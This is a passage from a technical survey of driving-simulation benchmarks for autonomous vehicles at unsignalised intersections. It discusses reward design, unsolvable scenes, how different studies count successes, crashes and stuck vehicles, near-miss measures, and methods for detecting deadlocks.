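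They therefore gave no penalty for a timeout, so that their agent could wait for other vehicles to pass. They also avoided giving progress too little weight, since the agent might then learn never to move. Three versions of the reward had these results at the highest density:

| What the reward covers | Success | Crash | Off the road | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress and traffic rules | 21.2% | 61.9% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
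| The same, plus driving style and comfort | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| The same, plus risk | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% | 0.0% |

The risk term penalises the agent before any contact, when it gets too close to another vehicle or is on course to hit one soon. It lowered the crash rate by 24 percentage points but raised the success rate by only 12, because 13% of runs now ended off the road. Comparing only collision rates would therefore overstate the improvement by a factor of two. The agent rarely timed out under any of the three rewards, so leaving timeouts unpenalised did not make it sit and wait.

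Stopping conditions can change the results without affecting how the agents drive. In highway-env, an episode ends as soon as any agent crashes, but it does not end in success until all of them have arrived. If each agent has an independent 5% chance of crashing, at least one crash will occur in almost 10% of episodes with two agents and almost 19% with four. The organisers of the 2022 Driving SMARTS competition removed crashed agents from the scene so that they could not block others. MetaDrive's safety tasks let a car drive on after a collision, so a study needs a rule for counting runs in which a car crashes and still arrives.

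### SMARTS in 2020

Zhou and colleagues assembled SMARTS from several programs so researchers could replace one part without rebuilding the rest. SUMO drives the ordinary traffic, and a physics engine calculates how each vehicle responds to its controls. Another component can plan special manoeuvres such as a U-turn.

The designer can mark out a region around a junction, called a bubble. When a SUMO car enters the bubble, the simulator can hand it over to a more sophisticated driver from the "Social Agent Zoo", a library of driver models. Some of these models are hand-written, and others can be trained on recordings or by reinforcement learning. The sophisticated drivers need more computation but run only inside bubbles, so a researcher can simulate the traffic of a whole city.

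In the intersection task, agents start on any of the four approaches, and each has its own destination. Zhou and colleagues trained seven algorithms with the same observations, actions and rewards. They tested each algorithm over ten episodes without background vehicles and ten with random ones. With DQN and PPO, each agent learns only from its own experience. MAAC, MFAC, MADDPG and Net-Q let agents use information from others during training, and CommNet controls all the agents centrally.

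| Algorithm | Crash, no other traffic | Completed, no other traffic | Crash, random traffic | Completed, random traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 83% | 20% | 92% | 5% |
| PPO | 10% | 7% | 50% | 45% |
| MAAC | 0% | 100% | 32% | 68% |
| MFAC | 54% | 40% | 62% | 37% |
| Net-Q | 40% | 23% | 75% | 20% |
| CommNet | 30% | 70% | 50% | 45% |
| MADDPG | 0% | 100% | 30% | 70% |

These results date from 2020 and don't show what current methods can do. They are rough even as a measure of methods from that time. Ten episodes are too few to distinguish MADDPG's 70% from MAAC's 68%, and DQN's two rates without other traffic add up to 103%. For CommNet on another task, in which two streams of cars weave through each other, the paper reports a crash rate of 70% in one table and 46% in another.

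At the junction without other traffic, 10% of PPO's agents crashed and 7% arrived, so about 83% did neither. PPO completed far more of its runs with random traffic, although Zhou and colleagues write that all the algorithms scored higher without it. They don't explain why PPO differed. The policy may have learned to stay put only when there was no other traffic.

Zhou and colleagues believe MADDPG did best because its agents had extra information about one another during training. That may be part of the reason, but Net-Q's agents also shared information and did worse than PPO in traffic.

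### The competition and SMARTS 2.0

*Driving SMARTS Competition at NeurIPS 2022* (Rasouli, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) describes the competition's 128 scenes, which ranged from cruising on a highway to turning left at an unsignalised T-junction and crossroads. The simulator was designed for many agents, but the SMARTS task list has only one agent in each left turn. Several agents appeared together only in the merging and cruising tasks, and even there the entries treated one another as ordinary traffic.

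The organisers ranked entries by how many scenes they completed and used travel time, smooth driving and rule violations only to break ties. The teams therefore designed their entries mainly to complete scenes. The top two often broke traffic rules or changed speed and direction abruptly, while the third-placed entry completed a comparable share of scenes and drove much better.

Alban, Ahmadi and colleagues (2025) presented SMARTS 2.0 in *Getting SMARTER for Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving Systems*. It can replay traffic from more real driving datasets than the previous version, and users can turn any recorded car into one that reacts. Objects can block an agent's view, and agents can exchange messages by vehicle-to-vehicle communication. The new version is also faster in large scenes, running at 1,157 frames a second with 50 agents, up from 134, but it is somewhat slower than the old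 one with 20 or fewer SUMO vehicles.

Alban and colleagues then tested the three winning entries from 2022 and one baseline on turns at intersections. They replaced the completion rate with a combined score from 0 to 1. Rule compliance counts for 45% of it, saving time for 30%, smooth and centred driving for 15% and progress towards the goal for 10%. All four methods scored only 0.13 to 0.22 for saving time, and Alban and colleagues concluded that the methods were too conservative. The time scores also depend on how long the time limit is.

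A more serious problem is that the combined score can reward a car for not moving. A car that stood still in the middle of its lane until time ran out would break no rules and get full marks for smoothness. The published formula would give it 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, if a car that never arrives counts as having used all its time. The best of the four methods got 0.598. A designer who wants to discourage excessive caution can't rely on a score like this. The benchmark also didn't use the new messages between vehicles, which Alban and colleagues left for future scenes.

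### Scenes with no solution

In some scenes, the agent cannot avoid a crash from the start. Suppose an agent is 10 metres from the conflict zone and an oncoming car is 13 metres from it, both travelling at 10 metres per second. Each car is 5 metres long and the zone is 4. The agent can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared and brake at 4. If it accelerates, it leaves the zone after 1.5 seconds, but the oncoming car arrives after 1.3. If it brakes fully, it still enters the zone after 1.4 seconds, and the oncoming car does not leave until 2.2, so the cars collide unless the agent can swerve.

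With the same brakes, the oncoming car could stop in 12.5 metres, just short of the zone. But if it is scripted never to brake, no policy can prevent a crash. Starting the agent three metres further back would make the scene solvable, because the agent could then stop before the zone too.

Some test scenes may have no solution, so the best achievable score may be below 100%. If 5 of every 100 scenes are unsolvable, a perfect policy scores 95%, and a policy that scores 92% fails only 3 scenes that it could have solved. Without knowing the highest achievable score, a reader can't tell how much a policy could still improve.

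Recorded traffic creates a less obvious version of the problem. In 57 of the competition's 128 scenes, the background cars replayed the recorded movements of real drivers and did not react to the agent. Rasouli and colleagues report that in about half of these scenes, every method failed. The most common problem was rear-end collisions, which they attribute to the entries' conservative driving. If all those failures were unavoidable, no entry could have completed more than about 78% of the 128 scenes.

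Some of them were probably avoidable. When the agent replaces a recorded car, following that car's path normally avoids a collision. But if the agent brakes a little earlier than the original driver did, it may be hit from behind by a car that would have slowed down in reality. MetaDrive's guide calls such collisions unreasonable and recommends traffic that reacts, unless the agent has learned to follow the recorded path exactly. An illustration in *Waymax* (2023), another simulator based on recordings, shows four cars, driven by a simple formula, braking to avoid one that has stopped in front of an intersection.

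The competition plan *NeurIPS 2022 Competition* (Rasouli, Goebel and colleagues, 2022) notes that cars that don't react can resemble distracted drivers. It is reasonable to include a few of them in a test, but not to make all the traffic behave this way. Traffic that always brakes is also a problem, because an agent can learn to push in and rely on the other cars to prevent a crash.

Background cars can also make a scene impossible to complete by blocking the junction. In the Farama Foundation's *Intersection*, the developer of highway-env warns that background cars sometimes collide and leave the agent waiting for the episode to end. Even an ideal driver would time out in that scene. The cars collided because, through an oversight, they looked for others only on their own segment of road. According to the Farama Foundation's *Neighbour vehicles*, cars in newer versions of the scene also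 search the connecting lanes, while the old versions keep the fault so that researchers can reproduce earlier results. This means scores from the old and new versions are not comparable.

A SUMO user reported on an Eclipse Foundation (2022) mailing list that two vehicles entering a junction together stayed stuck regardless of which had priority. Changing the lane connections on the map solved the problem, but another participant warned that a bug in recent versions of SUMO could still cause deadlocks.

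A designer can look for impossible scenes by running a reference driver through them. Elsayed and colleagues tuned their T-junction traffic until a hand-written SUMO driver completed the left turn within two minutes in more than 90% of 1,000 random scenes at each density. They treat this success rate as a lower bound on the share of turns that are possible, since the best possible policy should do at least as well. The remaining turns, up to 10%, may be impossible or may just have been too hard for that driver. The reference driver also follows the same junction rules as the SUMO cars around it, while an agent has to learn them.

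A search gives a firmer answer about whether the agent can get through a scene. If the other cars follow fixed paths, their positions at every moment are known in advance, so a program can try sequences of braking and accelerating until it finds one that works or rules them all out at the chosen level of detail. If the other cars react to the agent, the program has to rerun the simulation for each sequence, which takes much longer. After the search, the designer can remove the impossible scenes or publish the highest achievable success rate alongside the scores.

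With several agents, the search has to plan for all of them together, much as Xu and colleagues' program did when it searched for good crossing orders. If the search finds a joint plan, the scene can be solved, but cars that can't exchange messages may not find a solution.

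## Counting successes and crashes

Suppose a researcher runs a scene N times with n agents in it and labels each episode as a success, a crash or stuck. The three rates add up to 100%:

success rate = episodes in which every agent arrives without a crash / N

crash rate = episodes with at least one crash / N

stuck rate = 1 − success rate − crash rate

She could also label each car separately. There are N × n trips in all, so

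crash rate per vehicle = agents that crash / (N × n)

success rate per vehicle = agents that arrive without a crash / (N × n)

### One set of runs, several crash rates

If 100 episodes with four cars each include six two-car crashes, all in different episodes, then 6% of the episodes contain a crash and 3% of the cars (12 of 400) crashed. Both are correct crash rates, so a reader who sees only "crash rate: 3%" can't tell whether three or six episodes in a hundred had a crash.

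When every crash involves two agents and no episode has more than one crash, the crash rate per episode is n/2 times the rate per vehicle, where n is the number of agents. The rates are equal with two agents, but with eight the rate per episode is four times as high. In a test with a single agent among background vehicles, the rates are always equal.

Now suppose that in ten of the other episodes, three cars get through and the fourth doesn't. Suppose also that the simulator removes crashed cars and that all the rest arrive. That leaves 84 episodes in which everything went well, and 378 of the 400 cars reach their destinations. Researchers could report these runs in at least four ways:

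| Method of counting | Success | Stuck | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| By episode | 84% | 10% | 6% |
| By vehicle | 94.5% | 2.5% | 3% |
| Collisions divided by vehicles that got through | – | – | 1.6% |
| Crash rate set at 100% minus success | 84% | – | 16% |

All four rows describe identical driving, but the highest crash rate is ten times the lowest. Published studies use both of the last two methods, though they may look odd.

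### How published studies count

Capasso, Maramotti and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Intersection Handling using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use one of the clearest schemes for classifying outcomes. They trained cars together at three junctions without traffic lights, where the cars had to obey stop signs, yield signs and the right-hand rule. Each car's trip is a separate episode, which ends when the car reaches its goal, crashes into another vehicle, leaves its path or runs out of time. The outcome rates are therefore per vehicle. Each test had 3,000 episodes.

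At the largest junction, with two lanes on each approach, cars that faced a stop sign reached their goal in 97.2% of episodes, crashed in 1.2% and ran out of time in 1.6%. In the other eight combinations of junction and sign, no car ran out of time and between 0.2% and 0.9% crashed. No car left its path in any of the nine combinations. These figures are averages over three to ten tests that ranged from dense to sparse traffic, so they don't show the crash rate in dense traffic. The results table prints fractions under headings such as "Crashes %", so 0.012 in the table means 1.2%.

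Capasso and colleagues switched to counting whole scenes when they tested separately whether the cars respected right of way. All the cars started together, and the scene counted as a failure if any of them broke the rule. That happened in 1.0% of 9,000 scenes at a junction with up to four cars and in 13.7% at the largest junction, with up to eight. The failure rate per scene was therefore about 14 times as high at the largest junction. If every lane had a car and each car broke the rule independently, the rates per car would be about 0.25% and 1.8%, a sevenfold difference, and the remaining factor of two would come from the extra cars. Capasso and colleagues attribute the cars' worse behaviour at the largest junction to the larger space, which lets them take a chance more often.

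*Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, from July 2026, counts an episode as a success only if all the vehicles cross without a collision. It calculates the collision rate as 100% minus the success rate. But an episode that reaches its limit of 50 steps is also a failure, so this formula counts timeouts as collisions. The study reports 35 and 31 collisions in 100 test episodes for its two comparison methods, with success rates of 65% and 69%. These figures don't show whether any of the reported collisions were timeouts. In another test, with five agents, the study attributes all six failures in 100 episodes to collisions, so the formula gives the true crash rate for that test.

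*Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (Dong and Guo, October 2025) simulates continuous traffic at a crossroads instead of separate episodes, and divides the number of collisions by the number of vehicles that get through. This rate depends on how well the traffic flows. One collision gives a rate of 0.1% if 1,000 vehicles get through, but 0.2% if a jam lets only 500 through. The paper has no stuck rate and measures delays by average waiting time and queue length. A first-come, first-served rule had no collisions but an average wait of 199 seconds, while the paper's learned policy had a collision rate of 0.1% and an average wait of 51 seconds.

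During training, Dong and Guo also counted a car as having collided if it slowed to below 0.1 metres a second inside the junction, and removed it from the simulation. They did this because their simulator does not register a collision when a car brakes abruptly and waits there, although the situation may be critical. The training collision rate, which includes these stopped cars, settled at about 3%. They switched the rule off for testing, so the 3% is not comparable with the 0.1% in the results.

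Other researchers publish only the success rate. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2021), in *A Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Autonomous Driving in Intersection Scenarios*, tested one car at an unsignalised junction in CARLA. In random traffic, their learned policy completed 95.9% of left turns, while a simple emergency-braking rule completed 71.3%. They conclude that the simple rules they tested are at a clear disadvantage in safety. That may be true, but the published rates can't show it, because the rule's other 28.7% could be crashes, timeouts or any mixture of the two. Their program must have distinguished these outcomes in training, because it deducted 350 points for a collision and 150 for running out of time.

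A designer who knows only that 29% of turns failed, and not how many left the car stuck and how many ended in a crash, can't tell whether to make the car drive more assertively or more cautiously.

*Learning When to Drive in Intersections* (2019) also counts a timeout as a failure, but it gives the ratio of collisions to timeouts alongside the success rate, so readers can calculate the rate of each. For example, if 10% of runs fail and there is one collision for every four timeouts, then 2% of runs end in a crash and 8% in a timeout.

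The table shows how seven studies classify each outcome. "Remainder" means that the study has no separate label for the outcome, so it falls into whatever is left over.

| Study | Success | Crash | Stuck | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (SMARTS) | Missions completed / episodes | Collisions / episodes | Remainder | Remainder |
| Elsayed and colleagues (ULTRA) | Goal reached | Collision | Timeout | Own label, plus another for leaving the route |
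| Capasso and colleagues | "Reaches" / trips | "Crashes" / trips | "Time-overs" / trips | "Off-roads" / trips |
| Liu and colleagues | Successes / tests | Remainder | Remainder | Agent controls only speed |
| Dong and Guo | None | Collisions / vehicles that got through | None; waiting time and queue length instead | Agents control only speed |
| *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* | Episodes in which all vehicles cross / episodes | 100% minus success | Part of the collision rate | Agents control only speed |
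| *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* | None | Collision rate | Deadlock rate | None |

The SMARTS completion rate must be an average over several agents, because one algorithm scored 7% at the junction, which can't be a share of ten episodes. Zhou and colleagues explain that collision and completion rates don't always add up to 100% because an agent may still be on the road when the episode ends. The remainder is therefore a rough stuck rate, but only if a car that crashes can't also complete its mission. They checked their explanation by replaying one algorithm's runs in another scene, where no cars crashed and 96% finished.

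A car that leaves the road without hitting anything has neither arrived nor collided, so the formulas at the start of this section would count it as stuck, even if it was moving fast. Counting these off-road exits as crashes instead would raise the crash rate of Abouelazm and colleagues' agent in the densest traffic from 38.8% to 51.6%. Counting them as stuck would suggest that the agent often waited too long, although it never timed out. It is better to report them in a separate column, since they usually result from poor steering rather than a misjudged gap.

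### A left turn with separate crash and deadlock rates

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, from August 2026, comes close to reporting all three outcomes for an unprotected left turn, in which one car has to cross dense oncoming traffic. The researchers varied how willing the other drivers were to cooperate and ran each planner 20 times.

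| Planner | Collision | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0% | 5% |
| Predicts the other cars without considering its own effect on them | 5% | 15% |
| Considers only the effect of its previous plan | 5% | 10% |
| Considers only the most likely response | 10% | 20% |
| Does not update the odds of each response as it looks ahead | 10% | 30% |

The study has no success column and doesn't define deadlock. If every run without a crash or deadlock succeeded, the success rates from top to bottom would be 95%, 80%, 85%, 70% and 60%. But some of those runs may have ended while the car was still waiting for a gap, which the researchers might not have counted as a deadlock. A single run changes a rate by 5 percentage points.

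The same study shows why raw counts are useful. It reports merge rates of 37.5%, 56.25% and 62.5% for a lane-merging test, also described as 20 runs per planner. None of these rates is possible with 20 runs; 37.5%, for example, would be 7.5 merges. All three are possible with 16 runs, so perhaps four runs were left out of the calculation, but the study doesn't explain the difference.

### When one crash ends the run

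Researchers also have to decide whether a crash ends the episode for every car. In *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, the first collision does. Under Capasso and colleagues' main scheme, a collision ends only the trips of the cars involved, and the other cars' trips end separately.

If a crash ends the episode, nobody can see whether the cars would have got stuck later. For example, cars using one method might get stuck in 20% of runs if no run ended early, always after ten seconds or more, but crash in the first ten seconds of 30% of runs. If crashing and getting stuck are unrelated, the researcher sees cars get stuck in 20% of the remaining 70% of runs, so the measured stuck rate is 14%. If she then improves the method so that cars crash in only 5% of runs, the measured stuck rate rises to 19%, although the cars are no more likely to get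 stuck than before.

She can correct for this by dividing the stuck runs by the runs without a crash, which gives 20% both times (14/70 and 19/95). This works only if crashes and jams are unrelated. But a crowded junction probably makes both more likely, so many of the runs that crashed early might otherwise have jammed.

If the episode continues after a crash, the count by vehicle depends on whether the simulator removes the wrecks. Suppose two of four cars crash in the middle of the junction and their wrecks block the other two. The result is two crashes and two stuck cars. If the simulator removes the wrecks, the other two can drive on, and the result is two crashes and two successes. Counting by episode is less sensitive to this choice because the label is a crash in both cases.

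Early crashes also distort average travel times. *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* notes that they artificially reduce the number of steps, so a method that crashes quickly may look efficient. Liu and colleagues avoid this by averaging only over successful runs, but that can favour a method that succeeds only when the traffic is easy. Their emergency-braking rule averaged 9.1 seconds for a left turn and the learned policy averaged 9.8. But the rule completed only 71% of its turns and the learned policy completed 96%, so the policy's average may well include harder turns. A fairer comparison would use only the scenes that both completed.

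### What a crash count leaves out

None of the crash definitions in the table of studies depends on speed. In *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, cars start at 72 kilometres an hour, while Tian and colleagues capped their simulated cars at 18. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the faster car has 16 times as much, yet a collision at either speed counts as one crash. Crash counts are therefore a poor measure of injuries, which matter a good deal at these junctions. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) cites US government figures showing that more than a quarter of fatal crashes happen at or in connection with intersections, and about half of those at uncontrolled ones.

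Most counts also ignore fault. In training, Capasso and colleagues deducted a full point when a car hit a vehicle that had priority over it and half a point when it hit one that should have yielded, but their results combine both kinds of crash. They also tested their cars in traffic recorded at four real junctions, where the recorded vehicles could not react to the car being tested. More than 99% of 2,702 episodes succeeded and none timed out, but a real driver in the other vehicle might have avoided some of the few crashes by braking.

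A crash count omits near misses. Two policies might each complete 1,000 turns without a collision, one leaving several seconds between the cars and the other a few tenths of a second. Traffic engineers study near misses as conflicts. *Analysis of Unprotected Intersection Left-Turn Conflicts based on Naturalistic Driving Data* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) treats a conflict as a situation in which road users come so close in space and time that a collision is imminent unless one of them changes course or speed.

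Time-to-collision is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their present speed and direction. Suppose a turning car is 6 metres from the conflict zone and moving at 4 metres a second. The zone is 4 metres long and the car is 5, so the car enters the zone after 1.5 seconds and clears it after 3.75. An oncoming car 30 metres from the zone, moving at 12 metres a second, would arrive after 2.5 seconds, while the turning car was still there, so the time-to-collision is 2.5 seconds. If the oncoming car were 60 metres away, it would arrive after 5 seconds, when the turning car had already left, so there would be no time-to-collision.

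Post-encroachment time is the time between the first vehicle leaving the conflict zone and the second entering it. In the 60-metre case, it is 5 − 3.75 = 1.25 seconds if both cars keep their speed. In the 30-metre case, it is 0.75 seconds if the oncoming driver brakes at about 2.4 metres per second squared and reaches the zone after 4.5 seconds. Post-encroachment time is measured from what actually happened, whereas time-to-collision is a forecast that a driver's actions can still prove wrong.

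A short post-encroachment time isn't always dangerous. The braking driver in this example reaches the zone at about 1.3 metres a second, roughly walking pace, and could easily have stopped. A driver with the same 0.75-second margin at a steady 12 metres a second would have been only 9 metres from the zone when the turning car cleared it, far too close to stop. Reporting the speed as well helps distinguish these cases.

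Researchers don't always use these terms in the same way. The "time-to-collision" rule that Capasso and colleagues compared with their method uses the time an oncoming car needs to reach a line extending straight ahead from the waiting car. This is an arrival time, which can be calculated whether or not the two cars would collide. The waiting car goes only when the shortest arrival time is above a threshold, which Capasso and colleagues set so that the car never crashed. The rule succeeded more than 99% of the time in light and medium traffic, but in heavy traffic the car often waited until time ran out.

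Real drivers provide a rough standard for these margins. Wang, Zhao and colleagues extracted nearly 7,000 left turns across oncoming traffic from recordings of cars and trucks in the United States. For each turn, they divided the oncoming vehicle's distance by its speed at the moment the turning vehicle crossed its path. The margin was 2.3 seconds in one typical case, and drivers left more when the oncoming vehicle was a heavy truck. If a simulated policy leaves much smaller margins than real drivers do, it is probably taking more risk than one would infer from its crash rate, though the comparison is fair only at similar speeds.

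### What a results table should state

At a minimum, a reader needs to know:

- how many episodes the researchers ran, with how many agents in each, and whether the rates are per episode or per vehicle
- how many runs ended in success, stuck and crash, as plain counts, with off-road exits in a separate column
- how the researchers detected a stuck vehicle, and the time limit
- whether a crash ended the episode and, if not, whether the wrecks stayed on the road
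- which runs the average travel time covers
- for the successful runs, how often the post-encroachment time fell below a stated limit, such as one second, and how fast the second car was going

Two sentences can give the main results of the invented runs near the start of this section: "Of 100 episodes with four agents, 84 ended with all four across, 10 with one agent still on the road at the time limit and 6 with a two-car crash. The simulator removed the crashed cars, and all the other agents got across." A reader can calculate all four crash rates, from 1.6% to 16%, from these counts.

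## Telling a stuck vehicle from a waiting one

A car still on the road when time runs out counts as stuck, even if it has done nothing wrong. It may have been waiting for a gap in heavy traffic, in which case it may only need more time. It and another car may have been waiting for each other, which a designer would fix by changing how the cars settle who goes first. If a software fault kept it standing at an empty junction, the designer would repair that car's software.

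Researchers detect stuck cars in three main ways. The simplest is to end the run at a time limit and count the cars that haven't arrived. Another is to use a standstill threshold, which means flagging any car whose speed stays below a set value for a set time. The most detailed is to work out which car is waiting for which, and look for a circle of cars each waiting for the next.

### Why cars fail to get through

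Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, applies to warehouses the four conditions for deadlock that Coffman and colleagues set out for computers in 1971. The conditions are that only one task can use a resource at a time, a task keeps what it has while it waits for more, nobody can take a resource away by force, and the tasks form a circle in which each holds something the next one needs. Four cars that have pulled into a crowded junction can meet these conditions, because each stands on a patch of road that another must cross.

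Müller points out that a circle is necessary for a deadlock but not sufficient. Suppose a turning car and an oncoming car each stop to let the other go first. They form a circle of two, but the road between them is empty, so either could end the standoff by driving on. Driving researchers also call this a deadlock, although it is easier to end than the one in the crowded junction, where the four cars may have to reverse.

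Cars can also get stuck in a livelock, where they keep moving but make no progress. Müller gives the example of two storage machines that both repeatedly back away from the same shelf and return. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) describes livelock as constant adjustment that never produces a lasting crossing order. At a junction, two cars might both creep forward, brake for each other and creep forward again.

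Starvation, another term from computing, means that one car never gets a turn while others keep moving. A car on a side road can starve beside a steady stream of traffic, and the average travel time may still look good because nearly all the other cars get through quickly. A stalled car stands still for no valid reason and isn't waiting for anyone. Any of these cars can hold up a queue of others that are driving correctly. If two cars deadlock and six more queue behind them, counting by vehicle gives eight stuck cars, although only two caused the problem.

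### Timers and speed thresholds

A time limit detects all of these failures, including livelock and starvation, but does not identify the cause. It also flags cars that were waiting sensibly and would have crossed a few seconds later.

A standstill threshold gives an earlier warning and shows which car stopped and where. For example, if the threshold is a speed below 0.1 metres a second for five seconds, the program flags a car five seconds after it stops. But it flags patient and queuing drivers as readily as deadlocked ones. It also misses cars that creep, because a car that moves forward half a metre every four seconds resets its timer before it reaches five.

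Averaging the speed over a longer period solves that problem. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how robots negotiate doorways, corridors and crossings, describes a method that reports a deadlock when a robot's average speed falls below a threshold. The creeping car averages 0.125 metres a second, so a threshold of 0.2 would catch it. But a patient driver's average speed also falls. The survey defines liveness as continuous progress towards the goal, and a car that correctly yields for ten seconds makes no progress while it waits. One car's speed alone cannot show whether it had a reason to stop.

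### Drawing arrows between waiting cars

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STCLocker*, look for the reason in the paths of the other cars. Their program, STCLocker, searches the CARLA simulator for scenes in which several cars running the same driving software deadlock. It records who is waiting for whom in a wait-for graph, a diagram with a dot for each car and arrows between the dots. The program builds the graph in four steps:

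1. It finds the cars that have stood still for five seconds, meaning that their speed stayed below a tiny value such as 0.01 metres a second.
2. For each stationary car i, it uses the car's motion before the stop to forecast where it was heading. It also forecasts the path of every other car j.
3. If the two forecasts overlap in both space and time, it draws an arrow from i to j, meaning that i is waiting for j.
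4. It checks whether the arrows form a closed circle. If they do, it reports a deadlock.

The program has to forecast because driving software, especially software based on neural networks, usually doesn't show what the vehicle is waiting for. The program makes its forecasts with a Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating an object's motion from a series of measurements.

Arrows can start only at stationary cars, so every car in a circle is stationary. A car waiting for moving traffic has an arrow to that traffic but none back, so it isn't reported. Nor is a queuing car that has an arrow to the car in front but none back.

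Cheng and colleagues tested Roach, a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning, and OpenCDA, a modular driving system that lets cars exchange messages. Both received exact positions from the simulator, which ruled out perception errors. The researchers ran the search for two hours on each of four road layouts, a crossroads, a T-junction, a roundabout and a highway merge. They repeated this five times and watched the recordings of the flagged scenes. They also tried a simple timer in place of the graph.

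| Driving system | Scenes flagged by the graph | Confirmed by people | Share confirmed, graph | Share confirmed, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | 65.4 | 46.4 | 68% | 46% |
| OpenCDA | 122.8 | 48.2 | 40% | 20% |

The counts are averages over the five repetitions, added up across the four layouts. (For Roach, 46.4 out of 65.4 is 71%. The published 68% matches the average of the four layouts' percentages.)

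The graph was clearly more accurate than the timer on both systems, but three in five of its reports on OpenCDA were still false alarms. Cheng and colleagues say errors can occur when a forecast is wrong or when cars move off again after the program has reported a deadlock. They chose the five-second window based on preliminary observations, and a longer one would presumably avoid some premature reports.

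False alarms also affect the comparison between the two systems. OpenCDA had nearly twice as many flagged scenes as Roach, and the researchers conclude that Roach cooperates better. But the two had almost the same number of confirmed deadlocks (48.2 and 46.4), so the evidence for that conclusion is weak. OpenCDA had more confirmed deadlocks at the crossroads (14.0 against 8.0), while Roach had more at the T-junction (21.0 against 10.6).

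The percentages measure how often the program's reports of deadlock were right, but not how many deadlocks it missed. To estimate that number, someone would have to watch a sample of the scenes it didn't flag.

The search deliberately creates conflicts, so its counts also don't show how often deadlocks happen in ordinary traffic. If one car would reach a shared patch of road three seconds before another, the program can make them arrive together by starting the early car 1.5 seconds later and the late one 1.5 seconds sooner. At the crossroads, Roach had 8.0 confirmed deadlocks per two-hour search, compared with 0.6 in two hours of random scenes. Based on the average time per scene, two hours covers about 100 search scenes or 130 random ones, so the deadlock rates are roughly 8% and 0.5%.

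### Two cars, three detectors

Car A approaches a crossroads from the south to turn left, and car B comes from the north to go straight on. The conflict zone is 4 metres long and each car is 5 metres long. Two seconds into the run, A is 8 metres from the zone, travelling at 4 metres a second, and B is 30 metres from it, travelling at 12 metres a second. If both kept their speed, A would be in the zone from 4 to 6.25 seconds after the start of the run and B from 4.5 to 5.25 seconds, so they would collide.

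Both brake instead. A slows at 2 metres per second squared and stops at 4 seconds, 4 metres short of the zone. B slows at 3 and stops at 6 seconds, 6 metres short. Neither moves again. In this example, the time limit is 20 seconds, and a vehicle counts as at a standstill once its speed has stayed below 0.1 metres a second for five seconds.

The time limit counts both cars as stuck only at 20 seconds. The standstill threshold flags A at 9 seconds and B at 11. For the wait-for graph, a constant-speed forecast can replace the Kalman filter. At 9 seconds, A has stood still long enough and its forecast path overlaps B's between 4.5 and 5.25 seconds, so the graph gets an arrow from A to B. B has been stationary for only three seconds, so it has no arrow yet. At 11 seconds, B gets an arrow to A, which completes the cycle, and the program reports a deadlock nine seconds before the time limit.

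The table adds four variations. A car counts as through once it has left the conflict zone.

| What happens | Time limit | Standstill threshold | Search for a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop and never move again | A and B stuck | A and B flagged | Deadlock |
| Both stop, B goes at 14 seconds, then A goes | A stuck | A and B flagged | Deadlock |
| B drives through without stopping, and a stream of cars follows | A stuck | A flagged | No circle |
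| B drives through, the road stays empty, and A never moves | A stuck | A flagged | No circle |
| Both keep creeping forward and braking | A and B stuck | Nobody flagged | No circle |

In the second row, the standoff ends on its own. If the cars accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, B leaves the zone at 17.9 seconds and A at 21.5. The same driving would count as a success with a limit of 25 seconds. Tian and colleagues' late-starting car at the roundabout had a similar problem.

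Each of the three detectors gives the same result for the third row as for the fourth, although A should wait for the stream of traffic but not at an empty junction.

### Excusing valid stops

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) separate those two cases in *COSAFE*. Their system, CoSafe, monitors simulated traffic from a roadside unit. Self-driving cars send it their planned paths by radio, and it forecasts the movements of all other road users. If it expects a crash, a missed stop signal, a deadlock or a stall, it sends replacement paths to the cars at risk.

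CoSafe looks for cars that have stayed below 0.1 metres a second throughout a set period, excluding those stopped at an active stop sign or red light. For each remaining car, it compares the strip of road the car was planning to cover just before it stopped with the strips other road users are expected to cover in the next three seconds. If two strips overlap, CoSafe draws an arrow between the car and the other road user. It classes stationary cars as deadlocked if their arrows form a circle, and a stationary car with no arrow as stalled. It does not report a car that has an arrow but is not part of a circle, such as one waiting for a stream of traffic to pass.

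These rules have weaknesses at an unsignalised intersection. They excuse stops at signs and lights but have no separate exception for yielding. If the turn takes five seconds and the next oncoming car is four seconds away, A is right to wait. But the oncoming car's three-second strip doesn't reach A's path, so A counts as stalled under the published formula. At an all-way stop, all four cars stand at stop signs. If the signs still count as active once the cars have stopped, the exception would also excuse the standoff that the right-hand rule can cause.

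Queues can also be mistaken for deadlocks. Wang and colleagues draw an arrow wherever two strips overlap, without checking whether the cars would be there at the same time. If both cars are stationary, they get an arrow in each direction, which makes a circle. A car that stops behind another waiting to turn left could therefore count as deadlocked with it, if the rear car's last plan extended into the front car's path.

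The researchers tested CoSafe with seven driving systems on the 46 routes of the InterDrive benchmark, 18 of which cross intersections. Each cell gives the number of events without CoSafe, then with it.

| Driving system | Crashes | Deadlocks | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 21 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 4 → 0 |
| UniAD | 142 → 12 | 9 → 2 | 8 → 1 |
| VAD | 133 → 6 | 1 → 5 | 8 → 0 |
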